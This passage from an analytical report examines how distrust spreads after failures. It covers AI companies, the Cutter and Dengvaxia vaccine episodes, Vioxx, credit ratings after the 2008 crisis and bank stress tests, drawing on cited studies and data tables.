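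Shared wrong answers weaken the defence that "ours is a different system", but they don't prove that models share dangerous behaviour, since companies add different safeguards and test for different things.

People also carry their opinion of a single system from one task to another. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people work with a simulated AI that was right 30 percent of the time when checking grammar, 60 percent when planning travel and 90 percent when answering questions about pictures. People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten percentage points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate three to four points higher.

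Biswas and colleagues treat this as a mistake because they think a rational person would start afresh with each unrelated task. That standard seems too strict. The researchers had fixed each task's accuracy separately, but the participants didn't know that, and a system's competence at one task is often some evidence about its competence at another. Within each task, people changed their estimates only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule. Spillover therefore doesn't always mean that people overreact to failures, since they can learn too slowly about a system and still apply what they have learned too widely.

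### Who pays for a careless company?

Spillover can weaken a company's reason to be careful. Suppose ten AI companies will each have a failure unless they each spend $20 million on a better test, and each failure costs the industry $100 million in lost sales. If customers blame only the company at fault, the test saves that company $100 million. If they blame all ten equally, each company loses only $10 million from any one failure, so its own test costs twice what it saves the company.

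No company then buys the test, and each loses $100 million from the ten failures. If all ten agreed to test, each would spend $20 million to avoid that loss. A common standard would therefore benefit all ten, although none would gain from meeting it alone. Each would also be tempted to skip the test while the others paid, so someone, perhaps an industry safety body, would have to check that every company had tested.

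This example assumes that spillover divides a fixed loss among companies. If the company at fault still lost $100 million and its rivals lost sales too, that company would have as much reason to test as before. But a careful company would still gain less from its care, because customers leaving a careless rival would be less likely to switch to it.

Outside the AI industry, one company's failure has already counted against others to some extent. Longoni and colleagues describe how the retailer Best Buy hired a contractor whose algorithm wrongly banned many customers from returning products. The resulting lawsuit also named other companies that had automated their refund policies. Suspicion of those companies was reasonable if they used the same contractor, but if they had only automation in common with Best Buy, they were being blamed for its mistake.

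How people describe a failure may affect whose reputation it damages. In another of Longoni and colleagues' experiments, readers generalized less from one brand's failure to another brand than from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm. Headlines that blame OpenAI for a faulty update may therefore do less harm to its careful rivals than headlines that blame "AI".

Under common standards, however, every company may rely on the same test, and a fault it misses will get through at all of them. One company's failure is then evidence against the others, as it was when several credit rating agencies misjudged the same kinds of mortgage securities.

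### Does distrust spread to the people who warn?

Participants in these experiments predicted whether other systems would fail or misbehave, or said whether they would use or trust them. None of the experiments measured whether an AI failure makes people less willing to believe warnings about AI. Someone who expects the next AI system to fail may find a warning about it more believable, but someone else may conclude that the whole industry is unreliable and dismiss its warnings.

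Longoni and colleagues' police experiment comes closest, because it measured trust in an institution. But participants were judging a department that would use an algorithm. They might have trusted a department more if it had warned people about one.

A little evidence suggests that people can judge humans and machines separately. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 219 people judged a technician who had AI support. When the technician performed badly, they trusted the technician less, but their trust in the AI didn't detectably change. Warnings raise the reverse question of whether a machine's failure damages trust in people. Researchers could test this by telling only some participants about an AI failure, then showing everyone the same warning, attributed to the company responsible for the failure,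 a rival or an independent scientist.

Under the shared-cause test, a failed product may be evidence that its maker is incompetent or dishonest. It is much weaker evidence against a rival, unless the rival works in the same way, and it gives almost no reason to doubt a scientist who had no part in building it. If the scientist predicted that kind of failure, it should make them more credible.

A false alarm can also damage the credibility of other people who warn about AI. Kevin Roose's "crying wolf" complaint was about AI safety advocates as a group, most of whom had nothing to do with OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Even if OpenAI was wrong about how GPT-2 would be misused, that is very weak evidence about whether Geoffrey Hinton is right about when AI will become smarter than humans. But if two groups base their warnings on the same flawed experiment, the flaw should count against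 both.

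## What happened to medical safety claims after drug and vaccine failures?

Most participants in the spillover experiments read about a failure and then said what they would expect or do. After a drug or vaccine fails, people have to decide whether to keep taking their medicines and vaccinating their children. Health agencies record many of those decisions, so researchers can sometimes compare what people say after a failure with what they do.

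### The Cutter incident

In 1955, researchers at the University of Michigan announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked, and the US government licensed it within hours, according to *‘Injections-While-You-Dance’*. The vaccine contained poliovirus killed with formaldehyde, so that it would produce immunity without causing the disease. But some of the first batches from Cutter Laboratories, a small family-owned company, contained live virus.

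About 120,000 children received those batches. According to *Vaccine Hesitancy*, 70,000 of them developed mild polio, 200 became permanently disabled and ten died.

The batches had passed the safety tests that the government required. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Paul Offit's book about the episode, describes several causes, including that manufacturers didn't completely understand the process for killing the virus. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* adds that regulators couldn't check every batch and relied on the manufacturers, much as California's regulators later relied on Cruise. The Swedish scientist Sven Gard had presented research indicating that Salk's process didn't work properly, but Salk didn't make the changes Gard proposed.

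Cutter withdrew its vaccine on April 27. In early May, the US Public Health Service halted the national programme while it inspected the manufacturers. Vaccination resumed within weeks, under stricter rules for filtering the virus and testing each batch. The government was now vouching for a process it had changed, so its safety claim was not quite the same as before.

Vaccination rates fell significantly around the world after the incident, according to *Epidemiological indicators*. In the United States the decline doesn't seem to have lasted. Reported polio cases there fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957. Polio epidemics varied a lot from year to year, so case numbers are only a rough guide to vaccination rates, but such a large fall would be surprising if most parents had refused the vaccine.

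The recovery doesn't necessarily mean that parents trusted the vaccine again. Polio terrified them, and under the cost-loss rule, a parent who still had doubts could sensibly accept a small risk from the vaccine to avoid a larger one from the disease. Many countries also later switched to Albert Sabin's oral vaccine, partly because of the Cutter incident, so some of the recovery involved a different vaccine.

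The public also didn't know that vaccine from another company, Wyeth Laboratories, had caused 37 cases of polio, because the report on them stayed confidential. By the shared-cause test, a weakness in Salk's process was a reason to doubt every manufacturer that used it, and the Wyeth cases were the best evidence of such a weakness. Parents who blamed Cutter alone may have resumed vaccinating sooner because they didn't know about the Wyeth cases. The new rules probably justified their confidence, but they couldn't check that.

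### Vioxx

Vioxx was a painkiller that Merck sold mainly to people with arthritis. It belonged to a new class of drugs, COX-2 inhibitors, that were expected to damage the stomach less than older painkillers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1999.

Merck then compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in VIGOR, a trial of 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, the drugs relieved arthritis about equally well and Vioxx roughly halved the number of serious stomach problems, but more people had heart attacks on Vioxx than on naproxen.

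Nobody in the trial took a placebo, so the result had two possible explanations. Vioxx might cause heart attacks, or naproxen might prevent them, as aspirin does. The researchers suggested that naproxen was protecting people.

*An observational study of the discrediting of COX-2 NSAIDs in Australia* cites research that found four times the risk of a heart attack with Vioxx as with naproxen. Naproxen might have protected the heart, but if Vioxx had no effect, naproxen would have to prevent three out of four heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. The exact ratio was uncertain because the research recorded few heart attacks, but a company that wanted to know whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them had good reason to run another trial.

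In February 2001, the FDA prepared two reports on possible heart problems with Vioxx, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Outside scientists urged the agency to ask for more safety testing, but it only required Merck to add precautions to the label.

On September 30, 2004, Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide. By then, trials testing whether COX-2 inhibitors could prevent growths in the colon had also found extra heart problems. *Responding Rapidly to FDA Drug Withdrawals* reports that about 2 million Americans were taking Vioxx at the time and describes the drug's effects on health as "unanticipated". That description is too favorable to Merck and the FDA, which had both known of a possible risk to the heart for more than three years.

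Merck's researchers may have believed the naproxen explanation, so none of this proves that the company lied. But a company is at least careless when it relies on a convenient explanation that is less likely than the alternative and doesn't test it properly. People should then trust its other reassurances less, including those about unrelated drugs.

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require safety studies and label changes after approving a drug. Before then, the agency mostly had to negotiate with companies over both. FDA reassurances about drugs already on sale should therefore be more reliable today, provided the agency uses these powers.

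### Did Vioxx discredit other drugs?

The Vioxx withdrawal seems to have hurt similar drugs. Sales of Pfizer's Celebrex, another COX-2 inhibitor, roughly halved in 2005. By the shared-cause test, some distrust of Celebrex was reasonable, because it worked in much the same way as Vioxx. But in December 2004, a trial also found that high doses of Celebrex raised the risk of heart problems, so its sales would probably have fallen even if nobody had generalised from Vioxx.

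The fall in use of COX-2 inhibitors wasn't necessarily harmful either, since some of the patients who stopped may never have needed them. In Australia, about 250,000 people were taking these drugs at the peak in 2004. Official guidelines reserved them mainly for people at higher risk of stomach trouble, but *An observational study* concludes from the rapid rise in prescriptions that doctors probably weren't following the guidelines.

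The effect on trust in the FDA is harder to establish. In *Reputation and Power*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2007) wrote that the agency's reputation for protecting citizens had "waned in recent years". The timing fits Vioxx, but this is a scholar's judgement about a long period, and the FDA had other critics in those years.

### Why do regulators fear some mistakes more than others?

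Carpenter argues that the FDA owes much of its power to its reputation. Companies cannot sell a prescription drug in the United States until the agency declares it safe and effective, and he thinks the public and politicians accept this partly because they see the agency as a scientifically accurate protector of patients. Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010) quotes his view that people believe it "generally 'gets it right'".

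An agency that depends on such a reputation has more reason to fear approving a harmful drug than rejecting or delaying a good one. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified, so journalists can interview them and Congress can hold hearings. If the FDA rejects or delays a good drug, some patients will die who might have lived, but usually nobody can tell which ones. Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin* points out that both mistakes hurt the public but have very different consequences for the regulator.

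Some lost benefits are even harder to see. Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that companies sometimes abandon a promising drug halfway through testing because they expect the FDA to turn it down, and that the press rarely reports these decisions.

The agency's most famous success also came from refusing a drug. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, would not approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe. According to the magazine Asterisk, a bill to reform drug regulation was struggling in Congress until the Washington Post called her a heroine in July 1962. President Kennedy gave her a medal the next month, and the reform soon passed.

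A regulator with these incentives should resemble the source in the earlier table that raises many false alarms but misses few dangers. Its refusal to approve a drug would be fairly weak evidence of danger, while its approval would be strong evidence of safety.

Vioxx seems to contradict this, since the FDA did little about a danger that outside scientists were pointing out. But the harm was harder to recognise than thalidomide's. A heart attack in an older person with arthritis isn't obviously caused by a painkiller, so the harm appeared only as a difference between two groups in a trial. The agency had also approved Vioxx by 2001, so acting against it would have drawn attention to the agency's own mistake. Carpenter has said that, until recently, the FDA put less emphasis on safety when regulating drugs after approval. The FDA's approval of a drug may therefore deserve more trust than the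 absence of later FDA warnings about it.

Outside pressure can also make delay more visible. Carpenter says in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) that investors, analysts and patient groups start asking about a drug as its review deadline approaches. A reviewer who fears criticism then has reason to approve the drug as well as to reject it.

### Dengvaxia and the warning that came true

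Dengue is a mosquito-borne viral disease. A first infection is usually mild or unnoticeable, but a second, with a different type of the virus, can be deadly. The French company Sanofi spent more than a decade developing Dengvaxia, the first licensed dengue vaccine. On April 4, 2016, the Philippines began giving it to schoolchildren aged nine and over in three regions where dengue was common. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* puts the number vaccinated by late 2017 at more than 830,000.

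Fry (2019) reports in *Epidemic of fear* that several scientists had foreseen a problem with Sanofi's dengue vaccine. In 2015, researchers reported that vaccinated children aged two to five were more than seven times as likely to be hospitalized with dengue as unvaccinated ones, though the numbers were small. Sanofi then limited the vaccine to older children. Scott Halstead, a veteran dengue researcher who had advised the company, thought the risk depended on past infection rather than age. He believed the vaccine acted like a first infection in children who had never had dengue, so their first real infection would be as dangerous as a second.

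Halstead and a colleague published this warning two months before the school programme began, and Sanofi disputed it in print. Antonio and Leonila Dans, two Filipino doctors, also wrote to the health secretary, Janette Garin, asking her to wait at least until the World Health Organization (WHO) gave its advice. The programme started a week after they met her.

WHO's advisers recommended the vaccine only in places where at least 70 percent of children had already had dengue, and advised against using it where fewer than half had. One adviser told Fry that they had been "very nervous about it". Many people nevertheless took the advice as an endorsement of the Philippine programme, just as many in San Francisco probably read more into Cruise's permit than the regulators had established.

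On November 29, 2017, Sanofi (2017) reported new evidence of the danger Halstead had predicted, though it didn't mention him. The company had analysed up to six years of data and found that vaccination could lead to more cases of severe disease among people who had never had dengue. It said that these people should not get the vaccine and that it would ask regulators to change the label. It expected to lose about €100 million as a result.

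In its warning, Sanofi gave figures for the vaccine's benefits, such as preventing 93 percent of severe cases in the approved age group over 25 months, but none for the new risk. According to Fry, over five years the trials had found about 4 severe cases per 1,000 vaccinated children without a past dengue infection, compared with 1.7 per 1,000 similar unvaccinated children. No participant died of dengue. "Severe" included symptoms as mild as fever with bleeding gums, but many Filipino parents took it to mean that their children might die.

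Between 80 and 85 percent of the vaccinated children had probably had dengue already, which leaves 125,000 to 166,000 who hadn't. At 2.3 extra severe cases per 1,000, the vaccine would cause roughly 290 to 380 severe cases among them over five years. This estimate assumes that one or two doses are as risky as the full three, which only about 370,000 of the children had received. The vaccine probably prevented more severe cases among the children who had already had dengue than it caused among those who hadn't.

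The US vaccine advisory committee later accepted that Dengvaxia increases the risk of severe dengue in people without a past infection. Its *Dengue Vaccine* (2021) notes that the increase in children aged 9 to 16 wasn't statistically significant, probably because the trials included few children who had never had dengue. The committee's conclusion therefore rests partly on Halstead's explanation, from which the same increase had been predicted before the new data existed.

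### How the warning became a scare

Two days after Sanofi's statement, the Philippine government suspended the dengue vaccination programme. Sanofi held a press conference to calm the public, and on December 11 it asked the government to lift the suspension, saying the vaccine was safe and effective for most Filipinos. The government accused the company of "dishonesty", according to Medical Xpress' *Sanofi urges Philippines to lift dengue vaccine suspension* (2017).

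Sanofi gave a warning and then a reassurance within two weeks, and the public mostly believed the warning. This was partly sensible, since the company had a great deal to gain from the reassurance and nothing obvious to gain from the warning. But both statements implied that the vaccine helped most children and put a minority at risk, so they didn't conflict.

Politicians had little reason to explain this. Benigno Aquino's government had bought the vaccine, and a rival, Rodrigo Duterte, had since become president. Senators held long televised hearings into the purchase. The public attorney's office investigated the deaths of 148 vaccinated children. The autopsies appeared on television and Facebook, and bloggers called the programme genocide.

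Among 830,000 children, some were certain to die with or without the vaccine. Even if only 2 in 10,000 children that age died each year from any cause, that would be about 166 deaths in a single year. Fry reports a good chance that Dengvaxia caused none of the 148 deaths.

Fear spread to medicines unrelated to dengue. Some parents refused other vaccines and even deworming pills, and chased health workers away, calling them "child killers". Officials interviewed for *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an 'endless' recovery* (Reñosa, Wachinger and colleagues, 2022) said that parents had also lost trust in teachers, because the dengue vaccinations had taken place in schools.

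Only part of this spillover passes the shared-cause test. Dengvaxia's danger came from the unusual way that a first dengue infection affects a second. The measles vaccine has no such problem and had been used safely for decades. But the same health department recommended both vaccines, and it had just gone ahead with a mass Dengvaxia programme despite specific warnings. Parents had reason to be more sceptical of the next new vaccine it recommended, but not of one with a long record they could check.

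Halstead and the Danses had predicted the failure, which should also have made them more credible. Yet Fry found that several of the Danses' medical colleagues called them "anti-vaxxers". Some of those colleagues blamed the couple's Facebook posts for starting the panic, but that is separate from whether the couple were right.

### How far did confidence fall?

The best-known measurement, *Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo, 2018), compares a 2018 survey of 1,500 people with a 2015 survey. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93 to 32 percent, according to *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy*, a summary from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, where Larson works. Strong agreement that vaccines are safe fell from 82 to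 21 percent, and strong agreement that they are effective fell from 82 to 22 percent.

The surveys measured strong agreement that vaccines were safe, which is easy to mistake for belief in general. VOA, for example, reported that only one in five people now believed vaccines were safe. Someone who moves from "strongly agree" to "agree" has started discounting the claim without rejecting it.

The Philippine Survey and Research Center, a polling company, measured how many people agreed to any degree. *An Assessment of EPI in the Philippines*, a report on the national vaccination programme by the government research institute PIDS, includes the results. The 2019 figure for strong agreement comes from Medical Xpress (2020).

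| Survey date | Strongly agree that vaccines are safe | Agree that vaccines are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 82% | 97.6% |
| Early 2018 | – | 65.9% |
| 2018 (Larson and colleagues) | 21% | – |
| Late 2018 | – | 75.5% |
| Late 2019 | 58% | 88.4% |

Counting everyone who agreed, not just those who agreed strongly, about two-thirds of people still thought vaccines were safe in the first months after the scare, and more than two-thirds of the lost agreement had returned by the end of 2019. Strong agreement recovered less. Confidence in vaccines fell sharply, but the headline drop from 93 to 32 percent exaggerates how many people turned against them.

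Vaccination fell less than confidence in vaccines did. The share of children who had received all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough fell from 72 percent in 2017 to 65 percent in 2018. A drop of that size can let diseases spread, but many parents who no longer strongly agreed that vaccines were safe must have vaccinated their children anyway. Their decisions, like those of the students who salted roads, didn't depend only on the trust they stated.

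### Was Dengvaxia really to blame?

Childhood vaccination was already declining before Sanofi's announcement near the end of 2017. The share of young children with all their basic vaccines fell from 77 percent in 2013 to 69 percent in 2017. In 2015, almost everyone agreed that vaccines were safe, yet coverage was at its lowest in decades. PIDS attributes much of the decline to vaccine shortages. Local suppliers repeatedly failed to win or fulfil contracts between 2013 and 2015, and national stocks of several vaccines ran low at the end of each year from 2016 to 2019.

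The Dengvaxia scare also doesn't fully explain the measles outbreaks. In March 2018, a health official said that the scare was "partly to blame" for them, according to *Dengvaxia scare partly to blame for deadly measles outbreak* (2018). But the scare began on November 30, and the government had been reporting outbreaks since December, so parents had only weeks to skip vaccinations because of it. Most of the children who could catch measles that winter had probably missed their vaccinations before the scare. The scare better explains why it was hard to vaccinate them afterwards.

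Some parents did refuse vaccines because of Dengvaxia. In *Factors affecting vaccine hesitancy among families with children*, about a third of respondents from two urban communities in Manila were hesitant about vaccines. The main reasons for refusing a vaccine were worries about safety and bad news in the media, most of it about Dengvaxia. People's explanations for their own choices can be unreliable, especially when they have already heard one in the news, but a vaccine shortage would not explain a refusal.

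Sanofi's warning is harder to separate from how politicians and the media portrayed it. Other countries that had licensed Dengvaxia received the same warning, and LSHTM says they simply updated their guidelines and labels. This suggests that the warning alone wasn't enough to cause a general loss of confidence. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Philippines had already given the vaccine to far more children than most of those countries, and a new label couldn't protect those children from the risk.

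Larson told LSHTM that the announcement was "a spark" that landed on existing political tensions. That seems right, but the anger was not only political. Politicians could exploit the failure so easily because it was real. The government had started the programme before WHO gave its advice, and both the government and Sanofi had heard the objection that later proved correct.

A comparison of 2015 with 2018 can't show how much each of these causes contributed. Larson and colleagues had no survey from just before November 2017, so some of the fall could have happened earlier. They also had no similar population unaffected by the scare for comparison. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* reports that confidence also "plummeted" in Indonesia over the same years, although Indonesia had no comparable dengue programme. Some respondents in 2018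 may have been thinking of Dengvaxia when they answered a question about vaccines in general. The controversy very likely caused much of the fall, given the fall's size and timing and the parents' own accounts, but nobody can reliably estimate the warning's share.

Later surveys are even harder to interpret because the COVID-19 pandemic may also have affected confidence. The Vaccine Confidence Project's *The Philippines* reports that 83 percent of Filipinos felt vaccines were safe in 2022, compared with 98 percent in 2015. UNICEF (2023) found that people in 52 of 55 countries saw childhood vaccines as less important during the pandemic than before it. According to *Proceedings of the second annual dengue endgame summit*, one speaker argued that fear of Dengvaxia had also reduced the uptake of COVID-19 vaccines in the Philippines and neighbouring countries. If so, some of the pandemic's apparent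 effect on confidence was a late effect of the Dengvaxia scare.

The dispute over Dengvaxia continued after the Philippines banned the vaccine in 2019. In October 2026, an anti-corruption court acquitted Garin and several other officials over its purchase (Laqui, 2026, *Sandiganbayan acquits Garin in Dengvaxia vaccine case*). By December, Garin and other doctors had filed perjury complaints against Tony Leachon, a doctor who had testified about Dengvaxia (Laqui, 2026, *Doctors file perjury raps vs Tony Leachon over Dengvaxia testimony*). Parents were also still hearing rumours. *Viral anti-vax posts weaponize Philippine inoculation fears* (Eugenio and Romero, 2026) describes a three-year-old boy who fell ill days after an injection in another vaccination drive. His photograph spread on Facebook with the false claim that the vaccine had killed him.

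## What happened to credit ratings and bank stress tests after they failed?

Filipino parents could not test vaccines themselves, so after Dengvaxia many could only guess which other medicines to doubt. Banks that lend to companies are in a stronger position because they employ analysts and can ask borrowers for private information. The 2008 financial crisis discredited some of the sources those banks relied on, and loan contracts from the following years give some idea of how the banks responded.

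### The ratings that failed

A credit rating is an agency's estimate of how likely a borrower is to default, with AAA as the grade for the safest debt. The borrower, or issuer, usually pays for the rating, so an agency that grades strictly may lose business to a more generous one.

Before the crisis, the three main agencies, Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch, earned record revenues from rating structured products, which are securities that banks build out of mortgages and other loans. deHaan (2016), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, reports that within two years the agencies downgraded 90 percent of one kind of structured product issued with AAA ratings between 2005 and 2007, and that 80 percent fell to speculative grade, or "junk". Historically, well under 1 percent of AAA ratings had fallen that far. Senior managers knew by early 2007 that the ratings had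 to come down, but the mass downgrades didn't start until July.

A Moody's executive said the errors made the agency look incompetent, or as if it had "sold our soul to the devil for revenue", or a little of both. If the rating agencies had only misunderstood a new product, they might still be good at rating ordinary companies. But if they had inflated grades to please customers, all their ratings were suspect, because issuers paid for the others too.

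### Did corporate ratings get worse?

deHaan checked the agencies' ratings of bonds from companies outside finance, using 130,654 yearly observations from 2004 to 2013, and a separate sample of 811 ratings of bonds that defaulted. Corporate ratings are unusually easy to judge, because researchers can count both kinds of error. A missed default is a bond that defaulted although an agency had rated it investment grade, or fairly safe, a year earlier. A false warning is a bond that an agency rated speculative but that didn't default within the year.

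| Measure | 2004 to June 2007 | July 2007 to June 2009 | July 2009 to 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed defaults, as a share of all defaults | 27.1% | 0% | 0% |
| False warnings, as a share of bonds that didn't default | 41.5% | 38.1% | 33.7% |
| How well ratings ranked bonds by risk (random = about 0.5, perfect = nearly 1) | 0.782 | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Ratings that fell more than three notches in a year | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
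| Average rating a year before default (20 = safest, 1 = riskiest) | 6.60 | 4.12 | 4.15 |

These figures can be used directly in the earlier probability model. A speculative rating should have multiplied the estimated odds of default by about 1.8 before the crisis and by about 3 after it. Investment-grade ratings also deserved more trust after the crisis, since none of the bonds that defaulted after June 2007 had been rated investment grade a year earlier.

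The improvement may be smaller than it looks. deHaan counted each agency's rating of each bond separately, so the collapse of one large company with many bonds could account for many of the missed defaults. "False warning" also overstates the other error, because a speculative rating means a bond is risky, not that it will default within a year. But nearly all the tests found an improvement or no change. The one exception, a test that adjusted for differences between bonds and companies, found more false warnings during the crisis itself.

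### Lenders trusted them less anyway

deHaan then examined 4,022 loans to companies that had borrowed both before and after the crisis. If lenders rely on ratings, companies with better ratings should pay lower interest margins. Before the crisis, a rating one notch higher went with a margin about 12 percent lower. After it, the difference was only about 3 percent.

The percentage gap between strong and weak borrowers could have shrunk without any loss of trust in ratings if lenders had added the same amount to every borrower's margin. But that should also have weakened the link between margins and other measures of a company's health, and deHaan found no such weakening for a score calculated from company accounts.

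A more direct measure of reliance on ratings fell much less, as lenders discounted ratings but kept using them. Some loan contracts tie the interest rate to the borrower's financial condition, measured by a credit rating or by something else, such as a ratio from the borrower's accounts. Of 1,364 such loans, 64 percent used a rating. After the crisis, that share fell by only three or four percentage points, other things being equal.

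Corporate ratings hadn't become less accurate, so deHaan attributes the discount to damage that spread from the failed ratings of structured products. The timing fits this explanation, because from July 2011, after corporate ratings had held up for several years, the link between ratings and loan margins regained about a fifth of what it had lost.

A comparison with Fitch supports the explanation less well than deHaan suggests. Fitch had rated fewer structured products and had been criticized far less, and the link between its ratings and loan margins weakened less in absolute terms than the link for S&P and Moody's. But lenders had relied on Fitch much less to begin with, and in proportion its link weakened more, by 78 percent compared with 66 percent for the other two.

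A study of the credit default swap market also found that ratings lost influence. These swaps pay out if a borrower defaults, so their prices rise when traders think default has become more likely. In *The Credit Rating Crisis and the Informational Content of Corporate Credit Ratings*, Cathcart, El-Jahel and Evans (2010) studied how swap prices responded to Moody's announcements about corporate bonds between September 2004 and December 2009. The responses were considerably larger before the crisis. They suggest damage to the agencies' reputation only as a possible cause, and this caution is warranted because swap prices were also moving for many other reasons in 2008 and 2009. deHaan left the crisis years out of the loan tests partly to avoid this problem.

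### Did downgrades lose credibility too?

Rating agencies that have given too many reassuringly high ratings may resemble the reluctant source in the earlier table, so their downgrades, like that source's warnings, may deserve extra belief.

*Reputational shocks and the information content of credit ratings* (Bedendo, Cathcart and El-Jahel, 2017) examined three events that damaged the rating agencies' reputation: the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the subprime mortgage crisis and a lawsuit against S&P. Afterwards, share prices reacted more strongly to downgrades, although the ratings hadn't become more accurate. The paper's explanation is that investors had concluded that ratings were generally too high, so a company downgraded by even a lenient agency was probably in serious trouble.

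This is some of the best evidence that a record of missed harms can make a source's warnings more powerful. It is hard to reconcile with the swap study, which two of the same researchers worked on. Both results may be right, since the studies cover different markets and periods, but neither paper explains the difference.

Share prices reacted less to downgrades after the US Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which made it easier to sue and punish agencies for inaccurate ratings. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang report in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* that a downgrade lowered a company's share price by an average of 2.5 percent before the law and 1.2 percent after it. Bond prices also reacted less to downgrades, but their reaction to upgrades didn't change.

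Dimitrov and colleagues argue that the law made agencies too quick to warn. An agency risked punishment if a company it rated highly defaulted, but was unlikely to be sued for giving a low rating to a company that survived. They found that the odds of a false warning rose by 84 percent and that investors, sensibly, paid less attention to downgrades. deHaan used a wider set of accuracy measures, found no such rise after the crisis, and thinks damaged reputation better explains the ratings' loss of influence. If Dimitrov and colleagues are right, punishing a source only for missed harms can make its warnings less useful, as with the FDA's refusals to approve drugs.

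### Was the discount a mistake?

Lenders had some reason to doubt corporate ratings under the shared-cause test, because the agencies had the same conflict of interest when they rated companies.

Other causes of the structured ratings' failure were less likely to affect company ratings. The agencies had been rating companies for more than a century but structured products for only about ten years. Outsiders can compare a company's rating with its published accounts, whereas the documents for structured products often gave little detail about the loans inside. Most companies also had ratings from several agencies, so they gained less from shopping around for a generous one.

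An agency can also respond to a damaged reputation in ways that make it less trustworthy. After a procedural mistake, S&P lost access to a large part of the market for rating securities backed by commercial mortgages. Baghai and Becker found in *Reputations and Credit Ratings* that S&P then eased its standards relative to other agencies and won back some of the business. It needed to win back issuers, who benefit from high ratings, so losing their business may have given it a reason to become less reliable. But these were again structured products, so this is only indirect evidence about corporate ratings.

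deHaan leaves open whether lenders were being rational or overreacting. On the record alone, they should have been more willing to trust corporate ratings by mid-2009, because the crisis had been a hard test and the ratings had done well in it. However, several of the economic models that deHaan cites predict that agencies rate carefully in recessions, when they are rebuilding their reputations, and carelessly in booms. This is a version of Sobel's worry about a source that builds trust in order to exploit it later. A bank making a five-year loan in 2010 had to consider how the agencies would behave in the next boom, and good ratings during a recession were weak evidence about that.

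It was therefore reasonable for lenders to trust credit ratings somewhat less in 2009. That level of distrust became harder to justify with each year that corporate ratings proved accurate, and lenders did start to trust ratings more. An AI developer that chose and paid its own auditors would create the same conflict of interest that rating agencies had, and a few years of accurate audits wouldn't fully remove the concern.

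### The American bank test of 2009

In early 2009, investors also doubted what banks said about their own losses. The US government responded with a stress test, which estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would have enough capital, meaning the owners' money that absorbs losses.

The test covered the 19 largest American bank holding companies, which held about two-thirds of the country's bank assets. Supervisors applied the same assumptions to every bank, checked each bank's estimates and then made their own. In May they published each bank's results. Ten banks needed more capital, $75 billion in total, and had until November to raise it. The Treasury had promised to supply whatever they couldn't get from investors.

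The stress test found more than half of the banks short of capital, though some analysts had expected a whitewash. Its favorable results for the other banks were more believable because the test clearly could produce unfavorable ones.

In *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010) used share prices to work out what investors learned from the test. Investors had largely guessed which banks would need capital, but not how much. When the results came out, shares did worse at banks with larger capital shortfalls than investors seemed to expect. As a group, the shares of banks that needed capital rose, probably because the total shortfall was smaller than the $100 billion to $200 billion that analysts had forecast.

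Those banks' shares had also risen in February, more than two months before the results, and the price of insuring their debt had fallen. The Treasury had just explained the terms on which it would supply capital, and the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, had indicated that the government wouldn't use the test to nationalise banks. Investors were therefore responding to the government's promises as well as its assessment of the banks.

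Other research is less clear about how informative the test was. *How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?* (2015), an International Monetary Fund working paper, also reports a large positive reaction to the test. Ahnert et al., in *Regulatory stress testing and bank performance*, note that Neretina, Sahin and De Haan (2014) didn't find a significant market reaction to American tests.

### The European tests of 2010 and 2011

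Europe's tests covered many more banks, about 90 each year, but they missed the danger that worried investors most. Several European governments were at risk of default, and banks held large amounts of their debt. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011) explains that the 2010 test reduced the value only of the government bonds that banks held for trading and assumed no losses on the much larger amounts they held elsewhere in their accounts. National supervisors also defined the required capital inconsistently.

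Two Irish banks passed the 2010 test and later needed large amounts of new capital, most of it from the Irish government. In November 2010, Ireland asked for a rescue from the European Union and the IMF. According to *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing*, the Belgian bank Dexia and the Spanish bank Bankia passed the 2011 test and needed major restructuring within months.

The 2011 test still left out a government default. Including one would have been awkward for European authorities, because they would have been publicly planning for one of their own governments to go bankrupt. They had an interest in the result, as a rating agency paid by issuers does.

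The following figures from *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* cover roughly the six months before and after each announcement. The last column shows the change in the price of insuring government debt against default, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A rise suggests that investors grew more worried that governments could not repay their debts, including any they took on to rescue banks.

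| Test | Change in bank and financial shares afterwards | Daily volatility, before and after | Change in price of insuring government debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2009 | +19.1% | 6.4%, then 2.5% | −7 basis points |
| European Union, 2010 | +2.3% | 2.2%, then 1.4% | +52 basis points |
| European Union, 2011 | −21.7% | 1.2%, then 2.9% | +67 basis points |
| Ireland, 2011 (from the IMF's review) | +78.9% | 4.1%, then 3.7% | −193 basis points |
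| Spain, final test of 2012 | −5.6% | 2.8%, then 1.7% | −90 basis points |

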